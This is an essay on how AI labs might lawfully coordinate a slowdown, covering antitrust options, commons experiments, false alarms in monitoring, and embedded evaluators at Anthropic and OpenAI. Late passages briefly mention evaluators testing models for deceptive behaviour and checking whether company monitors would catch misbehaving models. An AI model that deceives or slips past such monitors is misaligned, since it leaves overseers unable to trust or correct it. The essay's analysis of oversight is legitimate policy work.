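The simplest course is to leave the law as it is. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One existing law requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. This could cover shared work on safety techniques. But the law was not written for companies that want to agree to do less research, and legal uncertainty alone may be enough to keep them from discussing it.

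The agencies could reassure the labs through guidance or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on 17 November. The most common view was that guidance would help but Congress should not create an exemption. Agencies can revise guidance as the technology changes. But a letter doesn't bind judges, states or private plaintiffs, so the Buist plaintiffs could have sued even if the labs had one. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They have since opened a public inquiry into new ones, and several respondents have asked them to protect AI safety work.

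A standards body, such as the one Hassabis proposed, would let labs develop common tests openly, with outsiders taking part. One of the Chamber's experts thought this could work under current law. Another warned that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Congress has given standards bodies some protection from antitrust damages, but that protection does not cover participating companies. A standard for testing models carries less legal risk than one that dictates when a lab may train its next model.

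Only Congress could give labs firm protection for a detailed pause with checks and penalties, because a statutory exemption can bind courts and private plaintiffs as well as federal agencies. Almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted one. They feared that Congress would write rules that soon became obsolete or served short-term politics. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request a ruse and propose structured safety talks until Washington leads. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that keep it from protecting ordinary collusion.

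Congress could instead require every frontier developer to stop when a model crosses a set threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A law would also address the objection from Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, that private agreements between profit-making companies should not control AI safety. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

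Government officials could also host the talks, as Amodei suggested. They could set the agenda, keep a record and stop anyone who started discussing prices or launch dates. But official approval does not make an illegal agreement legal unless a statute says so. Elbert Gary told the Attorney General about the steelmakers' dinners, and the government still sued later. The talks would also need a willing host, and the labs did not have one that autumn.

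The labs would face the same problem if they moved the talks to Europe. The European Union's main competition rule covers agreements that limit "technical development", and British law uses the same words. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the agreement. The EU does exempt some joint research, but the passage of its rules quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) justifies this partly by the quicker launch of new products, which a pause would delay.

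### What can the labs safely discuss?

In that longer survey, Felstead lists ways for labs to cooperate, from testing each other's models to a joint pause, and the antitrust concerns they raise. The concerns are limits on output, price-fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. The table applies them to the kinds of talk that labs have tried or proposed. The ratings are inferences from the general rules, since no court has yet ruled on a pause by AI labs.

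| Kind of talk | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the government for rules that bind everyone | Low | Courts let competitors lobby together |
| Announcing a lab's own pause, whatever rivals do | Low | There is no agreement |
| Sharing safety methods and reports of accidents | Low | It can improve every lab's products |
| Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | Low, if testers keep business plans out | It finds faults that one lab might miss |
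| Publishing figures on training progress | Moderate | Rivals learn about future products, but so do customers |
| Promising to hold back if rivals do | Moderate to high | A rival's matching step can look like acceptance |
| Having one auditor trigger pauses at several labs | High | Separate contracts can work like a joint one |
| Agreeing on caps, dates and penalties | Highest | It closely resembles a limit on output |

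The subscribers in Buist say they do not object to the joint requests in the first row, but such a request can still be evidence about other conduct. The subscribers quote the employees' July statement, which some executives signed, to show that the companies saw competition as the obstacle to slowing down.

The labs could get some of the benefit of an agreement without making one. A lab could publish a rule stating which test results would make it stop, and follow that rule unconditionally. If other labs independently adopted similar rules, each would know roughly when the others would stop. This would be lawful as long as each lab really decided alone. But after months of meetings between the companies, a jury might doubt that four labs had each chosen the same threshold independently.

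## What monitoring and penalties do promises need?

A lab that publishes a rule for when it will stop training still has to convince its rivals that it is following the rule, and the rivals need some way to respond if it is not. The experiments on communication suggest that promises have some value even without penalties, contrary to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim in 1651 that "Covenants, without the sword, are but words." But cooperation in those experiments often declined over time, and penalties might have prevented that.

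### Talk, fines and both

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave groups of eight students a shared resource to use over many rounds. In the harder version of the game, each student had 25 tokens per round. A token in a safe market always paid 5 cents. Tokens in the shared resource paid the group 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, where *X* is the number of tokens that all eight put in, and the students split this in proportion to the tokens each had put in.

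The group earns the most when it puts 36 tokens in the resource, 324 cents more than it would earn by putting them in the safe market. But each extra token lowers the return on everyone else's. If all eight students care only about their own earnings, they put in 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, and the gain falls to 128 cents, about 40 per cent of the maximum. At 72 tokens the gain is zero.

Some groups could talk, either once or before every round. In others, the students could see how many tokens each player had used and pay a fee to fine one player a larger amount. The experimenters kept the fees and the fines. Some groups could talk once and then decide whether to allow fines. The table shows how much of the possible gain each kind of group reached.

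| Condition | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, group rejects fines | 56% | 56% |
| Talk once, group chooses fines | 93% | 90% |

One conversation more than doubled the gain without any enforcement. Fines without conversation reduced overuse somewhat, but the students spent so much on fining each other that they ended up worse off than groups with no fines. They had never agreed on how much each should take, so students who were fined couldn't tell from the fine what to do differently, and some fined others in revenge.

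Members of groups that talked and then chose fines broke their agreement in about 4 per cent of decisions, compared with 42 per cent in groups that rejected fines. Because the groups chose for themselves, those that adopted fines may have been more determined to cooperate from the start, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the fines.

Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) tested the same question in a more realistic setting in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*. Players moved around a screen collecting tokens that grew back over time, so a group that harvested too quickly could ruin its resource. Players again paid to punish each other, but punishment did not raise the harvest unless they could also communicate.

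Penalties look better when averaged over many experiments. In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011), Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange combined 187 comparisons and found an effect on cooperation of *d* = 0.70 for punishments and 0.51 for rewards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both are at least as large as the 0.46 that Jin and colleagues found for communication. But these figures measure cooperation and leave out what the penalties cost. In the students' game, fines without communication also increased cooperation, but they made everybody poorer.

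### Fishers who watch one another

Outside the laboratory, people who share a resource often organise themselves, monitor one another and punish those who break their commitments. The 1991 version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* points to fishers, irrigators and herders who have done this. Elinor Ostrom collected many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, listed their fishing spots and assigned them by lot each September. Every day each boat moved one spot along, so everyone got a turn at the best places. A fisher who arrived at a good spot and found somebody else there knew at once who had broken the rule, and had good reason to complain. Farmers who take turns with irrigation water watch each other in the same way, since the next farmer is waiting for the current one to finish. Neither system needs many inspectors, because the person whom cheating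 would hurt is already there to notice it.

Penalties in these communities usually start small, perhaps with a modest fine or a scolding, and rise to larger fines and finally exclusion for repeated or serious offences. Ostrom argued that even a small fine reminds the offender of the rule and assures everyone else that cheats get caught. A farmer who took extra water in a desperate season can pay a small fine and stay in the system, but a ruinous penalty would give him a reason to fight it.

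Ostrom also studied failed fisheries and irrigation systems, most of which lacked monitors and graduated penalties. This makes the pattern more convincing than successes alone would, though the cases are still not a random sample.

Fishers in Alanya could easily monitor each other because they took turns at the same fishing spots. AI labs don't take turns in each other's data centres, so they wouldn't notice a rival's secret training run in the ordinary course of their work. They would have to place observers in those data centres and decide what to do when the observers are wrong.

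### The damage a false alarm can do

Suppose two labs have promised to hold back, and a monitor looks for secret training runs every month. It catches 90 per cent of breaches, but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of months without one. If a breach happens in 2 per cent of months, the monitor catches 18 of the 20 breaches in 1,000 months. It also raises false alarms in 49 of the other 980 months, so nearly three in four alarms are false. If both labs keep their word for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent.

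Under a grim trigger, that alarm would end the agreement for good. In the two-lab game, where each lab gives the next round 0.9 times the weight of the current one, joint restraint is worth 30 points to each lab if monitoring is perfect, and permanent racing is worth 10. If false alarms occur in 5 per cent of rounds, a grim trigger reduces the value of the agreement to about 23.8. If the labs instead race for two rounds after an alarm and then return to restraint, the agreement is worth about 28.4, and the threat of racing still deters cheating.

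Checking again before punishing anyone helps even more. When a second, independent test of the same quality also raises an alarm, the alarm is real about 87 per cent of the time.

In experiments, monitoring errors make penalties less useful. In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) let players in a long public goods game fine each other, but gave some players a record that sometimes showed a contribution as no contribution. When the record was accurate, stronger fines left players better off on average. When it was unreliable, moderate fines left them worse off than no fines, and severe fines left them about as well off as no fines.

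### Penalties only for those who promised

A penalty can also fall on conduct that was never dangerous. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a model in which two developers race for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions moves *s* times as fast as one that takes them, but has a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster.

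Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it and reach it *s* times sooner, but each loses its half with probability *p*. Both are therefore better off being unsafe if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 per cent when *s* is 1.5. Above that threshold, both would do better if both were safe, but an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. If developers copy whichever strategy earns more, unsafe conduct spreads whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent. The race is therefore a social dilemma when *p* is between 33 and 78 per cent.

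A regulator that punished every unsafe developer would help within that band, but below the band it would slow down work that benefits both. Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to sign a safety commitment, and punishing only those that sign and then break it. In their model, this leads to good outcomes at every level of risk, whether other developers or an institution impose the penalty.

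The proposal suits the labs, whose leaders disagree about the risk. But a lab that never signs faces no penalty, so it has no reason to sign unless the others will hold back only if it does. The penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught also has to exceed the gain from cheating. In the two-lab game, a lab gains 2 points by breaking its promise, so a penalty of 2.3 points is enough if a monitor catches nine cheats in ten, but the penalty has to exceed 8 points if the monitor catches one in four. Poor monitoring therefore requires harsher penalties, which do more harm after a false alarm.

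### What could an observer check?

A training run is much easier to hide than a battleship or a missile programme. A battleship takes years to build, and American inspectors could stand outside the factory that had made the banned Soviet missiles. A training run happens in data centres, on chips that are also used to answer customers' questions and run experiments, and it produces a file. Outsiders may be able to estimate how much electricity a data centre draws, but this does not reveal what the chips are doing.

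A training run that needs 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would occupy about 39,000 chips for a month or 10,000 chips for just under four months. A company with several hundred thousand chips could run the slower version alongside its other work without an obvious change visible from outside, but an observer with access to the records that assign jobs to chips could find it easily. With that access, the labs could check compliance with a limit on computing power, although a lab with more efficient methods could still make rapid progress under the limit.

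Release dates are public, but monitoring that starts at release comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also warns that a model may do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it.

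A more useful date is the day a new model becomes available to most of a lab's employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR used such dates in its study of Anthropic this autumn. An observer who knows when a model finished training and when staff began using it for research could check Anthropic's 14-day waiting period by comparing the two dates.

A limit on speed itself would be much harder to enforce. METR's main estimate was that a combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. If the labs had agreed not to exceed 1.5 times their previous speed, METR's figures could have been used to argue either that Anthropic had broken the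 agreement or that it had kept it. An agreement about dates and particular training runs would produce fewer false alarms.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Until this autumn, outside evaluators mostly depended on what a company chose to send them. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. It did not veto or redact anything, but readers who see only published reviews can't know whether a company has blocked others.

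Anthropic changed these terms on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access and publish its results. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can still require some redactions.

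OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' inner workings). The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Test scores of unreleased models, internal training metrics and about 15 employees in interviews | Conclusions, without the evidence that Anthropic redacted |
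| METR at Anthropic, since October | Much of what an employee sees | Results, subject to some redactions but no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected safety tests | Results on released models only |

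On 12 September, Altman promised evaluators employee-level access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Safety researchers told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) that it offers much less than he promised. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a weaker agreement in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. So OpenAI has already scaled back one of the few specific promises from September, though it plans broader access in 2027.

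The terms do include some protection against a company hiding bad news. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI turned down. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

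None of this yet checks whether a company has kept a promise to slow down. The OpenAI assessments examine whether models behave as intended and whether the company's monitors would notice if they did not. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, not for its size or timing. Transluce cannot publish findings about internal models, the models a rival would most want to know about.

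An evaluator could tell rivals whether a lab kept its promises without revealing test scores or training methods. Rivals need to know whether the lab started a training run before an agreed date, or let a new model work on its successor too early. The evaluator could answer yes or no, and labs would have less reason to redact that answer than the detailed evidence they protect now.

### The August risk report

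METR's work at Anthropic shows that an observer with access to private figures can catch differences between a company's public and private reports. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

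The public sentence was true, but it would have led a rival to think Anthropic was moving more slowly than its own staff suspected. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

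Earlier, in May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still accepted the claim because other evidence supported it.

These cases reflect well on both METR and Anthropic, since Anthropic let METR publish criticism that no outsider could have made. But because of the redactions, readers of the November report still have to rely on METR's judgement. On 4 December Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted version, writing that the details were commercially sensitive. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

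Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges wrote this before the October terms removed Anthropic's veto, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement whenever it likes, which was the other half of the objection. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, who are backed by an agency with legal powers.

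### Who could punish a lab?

Evaluators can report a breach, but someone else has to penalize it. Rivals could return to full speed, which is the penalty that the theory of repeated games relies on. That would hurt everyone, including the public, and after a false alarm it would restart the race needlessly. The other labs could make a milder demand, that the offender delay its next training run by as much time as it gained from the breach. This would slow the race, but the offender has to agree to it, and a lab that has just broken one promise may not keep another.

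Employees are well placed to notice a breach. They could tell the evaluators or resign, and a lab that loses its best researchers slows down somewhat. But a secret run may involve only a few people, and those who chose to work on it are the least likely to object.

Customers have the weakest motive to punish a broken promise. A company that breaks a promise to slow down has a better product to sell, so most of its customers gain from the breach, at least at first. Amodei thinks customers and the media can sometimes push other labs to copy responsible practices. That seems more likely for practices that protect customers, such as security, than for slowing down.

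Insurers in other industries penalize carelessness by raising premiums or refusing cover. They could insure a lab only if it lets in evaluators and keeps to its safety rules, as steam boiler insurers once insisted on inspections. This could work for ordinary accidents, such as an AI agent damaging a client's systems. It works poorly for the danger labs give as their reason for slowing down, a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for, because no premium could reflect the full damage.

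That leaves governments, which can fine a lab more than it gained and can punish it without joining the race. They can also impose graduated penalties, from an order to correct a report to a ban on the next training run. Amodei's proposals for legislation include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits, but Congress has not passed them, and labs face no legal penalty for breaking their current promises. Anyone who catches a lab breaking one can publish the finding, unless the lab redacts it.
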